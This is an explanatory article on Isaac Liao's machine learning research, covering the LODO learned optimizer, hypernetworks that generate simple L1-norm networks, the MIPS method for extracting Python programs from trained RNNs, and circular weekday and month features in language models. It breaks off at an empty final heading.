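# Isaac Liao's research on reading programs out of neural networks, circular features in language models, and puzzle solving by compression

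## Who is Isaac Liao, and what is the research about?

Isaac Liao is a machine learning researcher and a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. Liao's papers are mostly about training neural networks faster, finding out what a trained network computes, and making a network learn by compressing data. Liao wrote nearly all of them with co-authors.

Liao double-majored in computer science and physics at MIT from 2019 to 2023 and did undergraduate research on learned optimizers in the lab of the physicist Marin Soljačić. Liao then spent a master's year, from September 2023 to May 2024, in the AI safety group of Max Tegmark, another MIT physicist. The master's thesis, *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Liao, 2024), brings together three joint papers from that group.

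Liao began a PhD in machine learning under Albert Gu in August 2024. Liao's CV also lists a summer at the trading firm Jane Street in 2025, building models to infer unseen activity in partly observed markets. The doctoral research has so far centred on CompressARC. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) used it to solve a fifth of a set of visual puzzles with a very small network and no prior training. The paper took third place in the ARC Prize contest's paper awards, according to the contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

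### Gradient descent and the preconditioner

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of adjustable numbers called weights, adds a constant list called the bias, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. Training starts with random weights and changes them to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient and subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights.

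One multiplier for all directions works badly when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. For example, the loss ½(100u² + v²) has gradient (100u, v). A multiplier above 0.02 makes u overshoot the minimum by more at each step, but at 0.02, v shrinks by only 2% a step. If the optimizer first multiplies the gradient by a matrix that divides the u entry by 100, called a preconditioner, it can reach the minimum in a single step with a multiplier of 1. The ideal preconditioner for a bowl-shaped loss is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and using it gives Newton's method. But for a network with 95,000 weights, the Hessian has about nine billion entries. Quasi-Newton methods therefore approximate the inverse from past gradients, while Adam, a very common optimizer for deep networks, only rescales each weight's step separately.

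*Learning to Optimize Quasi-Newton Methods* (Liao, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022), published in the journal TMLR in 2023, introduces an optimizer that learns the preconditioner instead. It is called LODO, for "learning to optimize during optimization". LODO starts directly on the real problem, while earlier learned optimizers first had to train on a collection of other problems, which is slow, and those problems may not resemble the real one.

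In each round, LODO multiplies a running average of recent gradients by its current matrix G, subtracts the result from the weights, and computes the loss at the new position. Backpropagation, the usual procedure for computing gradients, then yields the new gradient in the weights and, carried one step further back, the slope of the new loss with respect to the entries of G (the "hypergradient"). Adam uses the hypergradient to adjust G. If G were an ordinary full matrix and there were no running average, the direction of the adjustment would be the new gradient times the old one. G would then grow when two successive gradients agree, because the last step was too short, and shrink when they disagree, because the step overshot.

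A full matrix would be as impractical as the Hessian, so Liao and colleagues build G out of sparse matrices. The gradient, padded to about twice its length, goes through 16 linear layers, each of which shuffles the entries in a fixed random order and then mixes them in groups of four with learned 4 × 4 matrices. The result then goes through the same layers in reverse, which makes G symmetric, like the true inverse Hessian. Because of the random shuffles, the number of layers needed for every entry to influence every other grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights n, so a step takes on the order of n log n operations. With these settings LODO stores roughly 128 numbers per weight, compared with two for Adam and 95,000 for a full matrix in the example above. G starts as a multiple of the identity, so LODO begins as gradient descent with momentum.

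### What the theorems guarantee

The main theoretical result concerns a bowl-shaped loss whose minimum wanders at random. In one dimension, let H be the curvature, G the preconditioner, b the distance from the minimum, and A = 1 − GH the preconditioner's error. After a step, the distance is Ab minus the latest random move. If A is positive, the steps are too short, successive distances tend to have the same sign, and the learning rule raises G. If A is negative, the signs tend to alternate and the rule lowers G. Either way, A drifts towards zero. The random moves help because without them the optimizer would settle at the minimum and get no more information about the curvature.

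Liao and colleagues extend this to many dimensions and show that G approaches the inverse Hessian. To prove this, they replace the sparse matrix with a full one and Adam with plain gradient descent, drop the running average, and assume a small learning rate and an initial error that is not too large. The proof therefore applies to many methods that learn a preconditioner by hypergradient, and does not specifically support LODO's sparse design. They show separately that when G hardly changes, the optimizer moves away from saddle points, places where the loss is flat but still falls in some direction.

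The argument for the sparse design is based on a theorem about what it can represent. With high probability, a randomly shuffled network with 2 × 2 blocks and enough layers can reproduce every sparse linear network of a given size. The extra depth needed is only logarithmic if random swaps shuffle a list as quickly as the paper conjectures. The theorem does not establish whether training will find the right setting.

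### How LODO performed

The experiments compare LODO with standard optimizers, each tuned by a search over its settings. The noisy bowl has 100 dimensions, with curvatures from 0.001 to 1. In a more realistic test, a convolutional network with 94,696 weights learns to generate MNIST handwritten digits pixel by pixel. The largest test uses ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

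| Optimizer | Noisy bowl, loss after 100,000 steps | Digits, training loss after 300,000 steps | CIFAR-10, test accuracy after 3,000 steps | CIFAR-10, test accuracy after 6.7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LODO | 8.99 | 0.696 | 84.5% | 67.4% |
| Adam | 15.28 | 0.830 | 87.3% | 86.3% |
| Momentum | 16.59 | 0.708 | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Yogi | 15.35 | 0.683 | 88.5% | 86.9% |
| RMSprop | 22.37 | 0.917 | 43.4% | 46.6% |

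On the bowl, where the theory applies most directly, LODO came closest to the best possible loss of 7.41. The nearest rival with manageable computing needs, a quasi-Newton method called O-LBFGS, reached 13.96. Much of that lead comes from comparing the methods by number of steps. When each method ran for 300 seconds instead, LODO scored 10.05 and O-LBFGS 10.80. G also remained far from the true inverse. Its error after 100,000 steps was still about 0.75, on a scale where the exact inverse scores 0 and a matrix of zeros scores 1. When Liao and colleagues froze a trained G and applied it to a new bowl, the loss exploded within ten steps. They take this as evidence for learning on the fly, though a matrix fitted to one bowl is unlikely to suit another anyway.

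The digit task is the best evidence that the flexible matrix matters. LODO finished second to Yogi, a variant of Adam, and no other quasi-Newton method converged. A version of LODO that learned only one overall step size reached a loss of 0.770, and a version with a separate step size for each weight diverged. Removing the running average also raised the loss, to 0.753.

LODO did less well on CIFAR-10. Liao and colleagues call it competitive there, which is generous, because it trailed every optimizer except RMSprop after the same number of steps. Each step also took about two and a half times as long as Adam's, so LODO was some 19 percentage points behind Adam after the same number of hours. The researchers acknowledge the slow steps and high memory use, and present LODO as a stepping stone for further work.

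### Why different weights can compute the same function

Training a neural network produces weights that work without showing how they work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a trained network's weights and activations, what algorithm it runs. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input, and the vector of them at a given step or layer is the hidden state.

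One difficulty is that different weights can produce the same outputs, as in a recurrent neural network, or RNN. An RNN reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state h as its memory. In the simplest case, each new item x changes the memory by the rule h ← Wh + Vx + b, and the network then outputs y = Uh + c, where the capital letters stand for matrices of weights. Suppose the task is to report a running total. One solution adds each number to h and outputs h. Another, which nobody would choose, gets identical outputs by subtracting three times each number from h and outputting −h/3.

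The same freedom exists with any number of dimensions. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W by AWA⁻¹, V by AV, b by Ab and U by UA⁻¹ changes the hidden state from h to Ah but leaves every output unchanged. In a network that remembers two separate quantities, such a change can mix both into each entry of the hidden state. Reordering the neurons of a layer is a special case, and a layer of 48 neurons allows about 10⁶¹ orders. Training starts from random weights, so it produces an arbitrary one of these equivalent networks. Liao gives this as the reason why even a minimal network that solves its task perfectly tends to look meaningless. A possible remedy is to search the equivalent networks for the simplest one.

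### Description length and KL divergence

Liao's work repeatedly uses a measure of simplicity from data compression. A good code gives short codewords to likely events and long ones to unlikely events. The ideal length for an event of probability p is −log₂ p bits, so an event of probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and an event of probability 1/8 takes 3. A model that assigns high probability to the data therefore gives it a short code. The description length of the data also includes the bits needed to specify the model, so a model can't achieve a short description just by memorising everything. The loss in the digit experiment above is a code length of this kind, but it leaves out the bits for the model. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and LODO's 0.696 nats per pixel is almost exactly 1 bit.

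KL divergence measures how many extra bits per symbol a code uses, on average, when it is designed for the wrong probabilities. Suppose three symbols occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The ideal code uses 1, 2 and 2 bits for them, an average of 1.5. A code designed for the probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 uses 2, 2 and 1 bits, an average of 1.75 on the same symbols. The KL divergence of the true distribution from the assumed one is the difference, 0.25 bits per symbol. In general, if q is the true distribution and p the assumed one, the KL divergence is the average of log₂(q/p) over events drawn from q.

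The same quantity can measure how much information a network passes through a channel. The amount is the KL divergence between the distribution the sender specifies and the one the receiver starts with, and training can penalise the total. Liao's work on generating networks and on puzzles depends on this technique. Liao was already interested in the subject during the master's year, when Liao's home page listed minimum description length first among several interests and described a course project on image compression that independently reinvented several standard techniques of this kind.

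### The thesis and its aim

In the thesis, Liao justifies the research on safety grounds, arguing that AI capabilities are growing faster than precautions and that the worst outcome would be an unsafe artificial general intelligence able to do dangerous things. Most existing safety methods, such as fine-tuning on human feedback, work from the top down and encourage good behaviour without guaranteeing it. Mechanistic interpretability works from the bottom up, by taking a system apart into components that people can understand. Liao compares this to biologists dissecting organisms and doctors then using what the biologists learned. Liao emphasises automation because large language models have too many weights to dissect by hand.

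The three methods automate different parts of the job. The work on circular features looks for the units in which an existing language model stores information. The hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, is trained with a penalty on the information it needs to specify those weights, which favours simple networks. MIPS takes a trained RNN, removes the arbitrary choices described above, and translates the rest into Python.

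Liao is specific about who did what:

- On circular features, Liao helped to work out the definition of a feature, ran the experiments that test it on toy data, and devised a technique for breaking hidden states into interpretable parts. Joshua Engels, the other joint first author, contributed the patching experiments that guided the work on individual layers.
- Liao led the hypernetwork project, with advice from Ziming Liu and Tegmark.
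- For MIPS, a project with ten authors, Liao identified the symmetries and wrote the algorithms that simplify the weights. Liao also contributed 14 of the 62 test tasks.

The stated long-term goal is fine-grained control over language models too large to interpret by hand, but only the work on circular features involves large language models. The hypernetwork was trained to generate networks with 16 inputs and 48 hidden neurons, and many of the RNNs in MIPS have a hidden state of five numbers or fewer. Liao's hope that the methods will scale is therefore mostly untested. Outside the thesis and the papers, Liao appears to have made no public statement about AI safety.

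## Can a trained network be converted into a readable program?

One way to get a readable network is to generate it in a simple form from the start, instead of decoding a complicated one afterwards. Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, tried this on one task, computing the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of a list of 16 numbers. A hypernetwork generates the weights of a small network with 48 hidden neurons, which computes the norm.

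The hypernetwork generates a weight for each connection in the small network from the connection's position and some random numbers. It applies the same learned operations to every connection, so it produces regular patterns of weights more easily than irregular ones. At each training step, it generates a full set of weights, the small network uses them to compute L1 norms, and gradient descent adjusts the hypernetwork to lower the error.

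Some useful weights follow no regular pattern. The hypernetwork can store such details, but it has to send them through a noisy channel from an encoder to a decoder, which incurs the KL penalty described earlier. A setting called β controls how heavily this penalty counts, and a higher β favours simplicity over accuracy in the generated networks. A third network takes β as its input and outputs the hypernetwork's own weights, so one trained system can generate networks for any β from 10⁻¹² to 1. Liao and colleagues trained 33 systems from different random starts.

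### Three ways to add up absolute values

The hidden neurons apply a smooth version of ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Two ReLUs make an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x = −3, the two terms are 0 and 3. Doing this for all 16 inputs takes 32 hidden neurons. Liao and colleagues call this the double-sided algorithm, and it was the only one they expected to find.

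The hypernetwork most often produced a different algorithm, which the researchers named the pudding algorithm. It uses the identity |x| = 2 ReLU(x) − x or |x| = 2 ReLU(−x) + x. With the first identity and the list (3, −2), the doubled ReLUs add up to 6 and the entries add up to 1, so the result is 6 − 1 = 5. A single neuron can compute the sum of the entries. Adding a large constant before the ReLU and subtracting it afterwards prevents the ReLU from changing a negative sum to zero. The algorithm therefore needs only 17 hidden neurons, fewer than the researchers had thought possible, although the generated networks almost always implement it imperfectly.

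The third, the convexity algorithm, only approximates the L1 norm. Each hidden neuron responds to a random mixture of the inputs, and the network adds the 48 responses. The L1 norm is convex, so its graph curves upwards like a bowl, and the sum of many randomly oriented ReLU-like functions has roughly the same shape. This algorithm always appears first in training and often persists at high β. At lower β, training can replace it with the pudding algorithm or the double-sided one, which is the most accurate and the hardest to learn.

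The pudding algorithm has to assign hidden neurons to inputs. Some hypernetworks memorised a particular assignment, which took extra information, while others appeared to draw one at random, which took almost none. To test this explanation, Liao and colleagues removed the encoder so that the hypernetworks could not use memorised details, and only the second group still generated working networks. A hypernetwork from this group could also generate networks for lists longer than 16 without retraining, and many of these were about as accurate as the original. It had therefore learned a general method for building L1 networks.

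The readable networks had a higher loss than a network of the same size trained directly with Adam, but that network's weights were so tangled that the researchers could only hypothesize about how it worked. People also still had to interpret the readable networks. Liao and colleagues identified the three algorithms by studying drawings of the networks, and only then defined numerical measures that sort networks automatically. They call the work preliminary, and it covers one very simple task.

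### How MIPS turns a network into code

MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis, starts from conventionally trained networks and also automates reading programs out of them. Michaud, Liao and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 preprint, *Opening the AI black box*, and published a journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box*, that December.

Their motive is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every possible input. Testing can't establish this, because it covers only the inputs that someone tries. Neural networks seem too messy to verify directly, so the plan is to convert them into ordinary code and verify the code. Their stated ultimate goal is provably safe AI systems.

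MIPS first looks for the smallest RNN that can do the task. In each RNN, one small network updates the hidden state and another computes the output from it. The search space contains about 75 million combinations of depth, width and hidden-state size. MIPS trains five networks for each combination it tries, moving to larger sizes until a network scores 100% on a test batch of 65,536 examples, then searches downwards for the smallest that still does. The resulting sizes often make sense. For example, to output the number from k steps earlier, the network needs a hidden state of k + 1 numbers, because it must store the current number and the k before it.

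Five normalizers then simplify the weights. The first three use the symmetry described earlier, under which the hidden state h can become Ah without changing any output.

1. Whitening rescales the hidden state so that its entries are uncorrelated and equally large. Its only purpose is to make the next step numerically stable.
2. Jordan normal form chooses A so that the matrix W, which carries the memory from one step to the next, becomes as close to diagonal as possible. With a diagonal W, each entry of the memory evolves separately. Some matrices can't be made diagonal, such as one that passes numbers down a line of memory cells, and for these the Jordan form allows ones just above the diagonal.
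3. The Toeplitz step uses the remaining freedom, the transformations that leave the new W unchanged, to simplify the matrix V through which inputs enter the memory.
4. De-biasing removes constants that affect the current output but can't influence later steps, and adjusts the output's own constant to compensate.
5. Quantization rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

The second step is sensitive to small errors, and trained weights are never exact. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (δ, 0) is already in Jordan form if δ is 0. If δ is tiny but not 0, the exact procedure makes the matrix diagonal, using a transformation that becomes unstable as δ shrinks. Liao devised an approximate version that treats small values of this kind as zero when it chooses the transformation.

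### Finding the variables

The benchmark tasks use only bits and whole numbers, so a network that solves one perfectly should need only a finite set of hidden states. It would then be a finite state machine that lookup tables could describe completely. MIPS tries to recover those states from the hidden vectors recorded while the network runs.

When the network stores bits, the vectors form tight clusters, with four clusters for two bits. MIPS tries every way of labelling the clusters with bits and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program.

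When the network stores whole numbers, the vectors lie on a stretched and shifted grid, or lattice. Suppose a one-dimensional hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides them all is 1.5. The network is therefore storing the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 and shifted by 0.2. The value for 3, which is 4.7, didn't occur in the data. In more dimensions, the integer autoencoder applies the same idea to the areas or volumes that the gaps span. Because real hidden states are noisy, the autoencoder tries many tolerances and keeps the lattice with the shortest description length.

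MIPS then searches for formulas that reproduce the lookup tables, a task known as symbolic regression. For bits, it can always write a correct logical formula, and it looks for a short one. For integers, it fits a linear formula if one works, and otherwise tries every formula of up to six symbols built from operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value. Finally, it puts the formulas into a Python loop that reads the input one item at a time.

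### Two extracted programs

For binary addition, MIPS produced the standard method taught in schools, with a carry. The program keeps two variables, the latest output bit and the carry. At each position it adds the two input bits and the carry. The output bit is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. To add 3 and 1, it reads the numbers from the lowest bit upwards, as 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0:

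| Position | Bits of 3 and 1 | Carry in | Output bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output 0, 0, 1 is the number 4, again with the lowest bit first.

MIPS extracted two programs for summing the last five numbers, one without normalizers and one with them. Comparing the two shows what the normalizers contribute. Here x is the new input, and a to e are the variables before each update, except in the last row, which uses their updated values.

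| | Without normalizers | With normalizers |
|---|---|---|
| New a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
| New d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | 483 − d | a + b + c + d + e |

Both programs give the right answers, but only the second is easy to understand from its code. It keeps the last five numbers in a row, shifts them one place at each step, and adds them up. On some tasks, whether MIPS succeeded at all also depended on the normalizers.

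### Results on the benchmark

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024. A method solved a task if it produced a Python program with 100% accuracy. MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. Both solved 19 of the tasks, only MIPS solved 13, only GPT-4 Turbo solved 11, and neither solved the other 19.

The results depend heavily on the kind of formula involved. The benchmark table lists which part of MIPS is responsible for each task, and grouping the results that way gives the following counts:

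| Formula needed | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Logical, on bits | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Other integer formula | 28 | 5 | 9 |
| Beyond what MIPS can express | 2 | 0 | 2 |

More than half of MIPS's successes are linear tasks such as sums and delays. Among the harder integer tasks, it solved running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, and addition in binary but not in bases 3 to 7.

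The choice of tasks also favours MIPS. Michaud and colleagues wrote the list by hand, aimed for tasks that an RNN could solve in principle, and dropped any that their RNNs failed to learn perfectly. They wanted to test the extraction, not the training. The success rate of 32 out of 62 therefore applies to networks that already work, and is weak evidence about program synthesis in general.

The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is even looser. GPT-4 Turbo was given one input list of ten numbers and the matching output list, and had three attempts, while the RNNs trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples. Its results were also erratic. It could sum the last four, five, six or seven numbers but not the last two or three. Michaud and colleagues say the benchmark can never show MIPS outperforming a language model, since language models can write many programs far outside MIPS's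 range. They wanted to know whether MIPS could solve some tasks that a language model couldn't, and in January 2024 it could. Language models have improved so much since then that the 13 tasks aren't evidence about current ones.

### Why extraction fails

Michaud and colleagues describe two main ways in which MIPS fails. In the first, the hidden states almost form a lattice, but noise or nonlinearity distorts it, so the lookup table contains a few wrong integers and no simple formula fits it exactly. This happened when the task was to subtract the absolute value of the previous number from the absolute value of the current one. A person could guess the intended formula from the table, but MIPS couldn't.

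The second, more basic problem is that an RNN can store information in a continuous quantity, which leaves no small set of states to find. This is why the method failed on the tasks of reporting the number that had appeared most often so far. Michaud and colleagues suggest adding decimal variables to the extracted programs.

Larger networks would bring further difficulties. The number of ways to label clusters with bits is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. Six symbols are also very few for a formula. MIPS needs a task with exact right answers, and much of what language models do has none. A language model may also store variables in other shapes, such as circles. The paper lists transformers, the architecture behind most language models, as a target for future work.

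### What the proof covers

The team translated the extracted binary adder program by hand into Dafny, a language with a built-in theorem prover, and added statements of what should be true at each step. Dafny then proved that the program agrees with ordinary addition for all pairs of ten-bit numbers.

There are only about a million such pairs, so a computer could also have checked each one. The proof mainly shows that the last stage of the plan can work. It covers the Python program but not the RNN, which could still behave differently on untested inputs. The guarantee is therefore useful if people run the extracted program instead of the network. For a large language model, that program would have to do everything the model does.

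### Programs from transformers

Work published in 2026 extends program extraction to transformers, which process all positions of a text in parallel. Their attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and small feed-forward networks then transform the information at each position.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on MIPS but changes the network to make extraction easier. In its Discrete Transformer, the memory is a list of separate numbers, each attention head ends up copying one number from one position, and each feed-forward unit usually combines two numbers. Training starts with weighted mixtures of the possible choices and gradually narrows them to definite ones. The researchers then identify what each head copies, such as the previous number or the largest recent one, and fit a formula to each unit.

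On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, mostly from the MIPS benchmark, the extracted programs were fully accurate on 20. Zhang and colleagues report 21 for MIPS. Their method also handled five tasks with decimal quantities, including a moving average and a damped oscillator, with typical errors below 0.01, which addresses the second failure of MIPS. However, the method works only on networks built for the purpose, and a task that requires carrying a state along a sequence may need more layers as the sequence gets longer.

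In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small GPT-2-style transformers into RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They first translate the whole network. The translation is exact if a simpler linear step can replace the network's internal rescaling, but the resulting program is enormous. They then delete every part that makes little difference to the output and, where possible, replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations. For one four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

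Huang and colleagues trained their networks on short inputs and tested them on inputs up to three times as long. Extraction worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which networks passed this test, and for nine of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed for the three tasks and three languages on which no network passed. This suggests that networks that learn a general method are easier to read than networks that rely on shortcuts. A program counts as faithful if it matches the network on 90% of inputs, which is a lower standard than for MIPS. The researchers think a simple program probably couldn't express a whole language model, but might express parts of one.

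*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes a method for writing programs that predict which tokens each attention head in a language model attends to. These programs could replace up to 30–40% of the heads without hurting the model's ability to answer questions. Of the three methods, this one comes closest to converting a working language model, but the programs cover only where the heads attend, and most heads still lack a good enough program.

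Another approach uses only a network's inputs and outputs. For a Stanford student project, *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, Tey and Jiang trained a small language model to write Python that reproduces a system's answers. On 11 hidden test programs, its code gave the right output in 91% of cases on average. They also applied the method to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had asked whether to buy various houses. The resulting rule recommends a house if it costs less than $150,000, has more than 1,000 square feet and is more than 0.2 distance units from a school. It matched 87% of Gemini's answers. Such a rule is easy to read and can be found without access to the weights, but it isn't guaranteed to match the model on untested inputs.

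## Do language models store some concepts as circles?

MIPS recovers a network's variables by assuming that its hidden states form clusters or a lattice. Extracting a program from a language model also requires knowing what shape its variables take. The usual starting point is the linear representation hypothesis, which in its older form makes two claims. First, a model represents each feature, or property of the input, along a single direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers have found directions for features such as the truth of a statement and the longitude of a place. Second, each hidden state is a sum of a few of these directions. In this arrangement, called superposition, a model can store many more features than its hidden state has dimensions, as long as the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are active at once.

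*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), which Liao co-wrote, disputes the first part and argues that some features need more than one dimension. Its main examples are circles on which language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order.

### What makes a feature irreducible

Any two directions define a plane, so the researchers needed a way to tell a true two-dimensional feature from two unrelated one-dimensional ones. They define a feature as a function that gives each input on which it is active a point in a space of one or more dimensions. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of that space splits the coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

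- The feature is separable if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The paper's example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The feature is a mixture if it combines two sets of points that never overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. The breed of a dog is an example if each breed has its own direction. A dog is a poodle or a beagle, so the two directions are never active together.

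A circle with points spread evenly around it is irreducible. Its coordinates aren't independent, because the horizontal position limits the vertical position to at most two values, however the circle is rotated. It isn't a mixture either, because a straight line crosses it at no more than two points.

Real data rarely meets such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b under any rotation, S = min I(a; b). Mutual information is the number of bits that one part reveals about the other, so a score near 0 means that the feature is separable. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band:

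M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

Here f is the feature's value, v and c set the direction and position of the band, and ε is 0.1. A high score suggests a mixture.

The weekday feature in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, scored 0.95 bits for separability and 0.475 for mixture, meaning that almost half of its points fit inside one narrow band. An artificial irreducible feature scored 2.68 bits and 0.18, and an artificial mixture scored 0.37 bits and 0.64, so the weekdays fall between the two. The case for calling them irreducible therefore depends on comparing them with typical groups of directions in the same model, which do worse on both scores.

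The researchers also revise the superposition hypothesis. In their version, a hidden state is a sum of a few irreducible features, each in its own low-dimensional subspace that is nearly perpendicular to the others. They prove that exponentially many features can still fit, but the number they can guarantee falls steeply as the features gain dimensions. If that guarantee is close to the true limit, a model is under strong pressure to use as few dimensions per feature as possible.

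### Searching with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states as weighted sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for using many vectors at once. Researchers often interpret each dictionary vector as one feature.

A circle doesn't fit that interpretation. An SAE with only two vectors in the plane of the circle needs both of them for nearly every point. With many vectors spread around the circle, it can rebuild each point from a few nearby ones, which lowers the penalty. In a test on an artificial circle, the penalty term was 1.93 with two vectors and about 1.27 with ten. A circle should therefore show up in the dictionary as a group of vectors that point in similar directions. Engels and colleagues search for such groups in three steps:

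1. They cluster the dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors.
2. For each cluster, they rebuild the hidden states using only the vectors in that cluster, which removes everything else the model is storing.
3. They plot the rebuilt points along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most, and look for shapes. They can also compute the two scores automatically.

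For GPT-2, the researchers sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors from one layer into 1,000 clusters. Three clusters contained circles, for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all the clusters by S(1 − M), these came 9th, 28th and 15th. Another way of combining the scores puts the months 105th, so their rank depends heavily on the formula. The ranking supports the researchers' judgement, but they had already found all three circles by looking through plots of about 500 clusters. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the feature is active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

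In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they inspected about 2,000 clusters and found circles only for days and months. The word "weekend" was between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" was between December and January.

### Testing whether the model uses the circle

A circle could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues chose tasks where a circle would help, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". If Monday is at 0 degrees, each later day is 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees further round. Adding two days is then a rotation of about 102.9 degrees, which ends at Wednesday. Rotation also works past the end of the week without a special rule. Saturday is at 257.1 degrees, and three more days make 411.4, which is the same position as 51.4, or Tuesday. Earlier research had found that small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic can work in a similar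 way.

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Random guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the tasks, so the circles alone are not enough to do them. The researchers ran the causal test on the other two models.

They first fitted a "circular probe" to the hidden states at the word for the starting day. The probe maps the five largest principal components linearly onto a circle, so that day number α lands as close as possible to (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). They then changed the hidden state while the model was running, a technique called patching. For "two days from Monday", they might move the point on the circle to Friday's position and replace the rest of that hidden state with its average over all prompts. If the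 model uses the circle to identify the starting day, its answer should move from Wednesday towards Sunday. They measured the change in logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next word.

They compared this intervention with three others: copying the whole hidden state from a prompt about the other day, copying only its five principal components, and replacing the whole state with the average. In the early layers, changing only the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole state, and usually better than copying the five components. The effect fades around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last word of the prompt. When they moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the results suggested that the angle encodes the day.

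One concern is that the probe learns from labelled days and so might partly impose the circular order. The researchers therefore repeated the test in Mistral 7B with the plane that the SAE clustering had found, and fitted only the positions of the days within it. A more negative number in this table means a stronger push towards the new answer:

| Probe, fitted at layer 8 | Effect at layer 8 | Effect at layer 6 |
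|---|---|---|
| Ordinary circular probe | −2.58 | 0.03 |
| Probe in the SAE plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The SAE plane was slightly less effective at its own layer but still worked two layers earlier, where the ordinary probe failed. This is good evidence that the circle exists independently of the probe. Together, the patching experiments show that the model uses the circle to determine which day to start from, but not that it gets its answer by rotating the circle.

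### From the preprint to the published version

The May 2024 preprint, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024), lists Engels and Liao as equal contributors. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 lists Liao third and no longer as an equal contributor. This version adds the ranking of clusters, the test with the SAE plane and a test of whether the weekday circle is continuous. It also moves "explanation via regression", a technique for breaking down hidden states, from the main text to an appendix. Liao claims credit for this technique in the thesis.

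Researchers use that technique to look for the answer as well as the starting day. They pick simple functions of the prompt, such as whether the starting day is Monday, and fit the hidden states as a weighted sum of them. They then study what is left over, add a function that describes the pattern, and repeat. At layer 25 of Mistral 7B, the starting day and the number of days, taken separately, explained 81.9% of the variation. The remainder formed a clear circle in the order of the answers, which an ordinary plot had not shown. Adding that circle raised the figure to 91.2%. Engels and colleagues suggested that the model might be using trigonometry to compute the answer, but they reported in the preprint that they found no small group of neurons doing so.

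The paper's title changed after a discussion among interpretability researchers about the word "linear". A point on a circle at angle θ is cos θ times one vector plus sin θ times another, so the whole circle lies in a plane. A linear map can read it, and the model can still add it to other features. In that sense the circle is linear. Engels and colleagues agree in a footnote to the published version that the features are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. They call the features nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

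The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a single feature. One can always describe a circle as two one-dimensional features, its sine and its cosine, and the researchers acknowledge that their hypothesis is a stricter version of the old one. The argument for treating the circle as one feature is that the two coordinates depend on each other, and neither alone identifies every point on the circle. For example, if Monday is at 0 degrees, Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine.

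### How common are such features?

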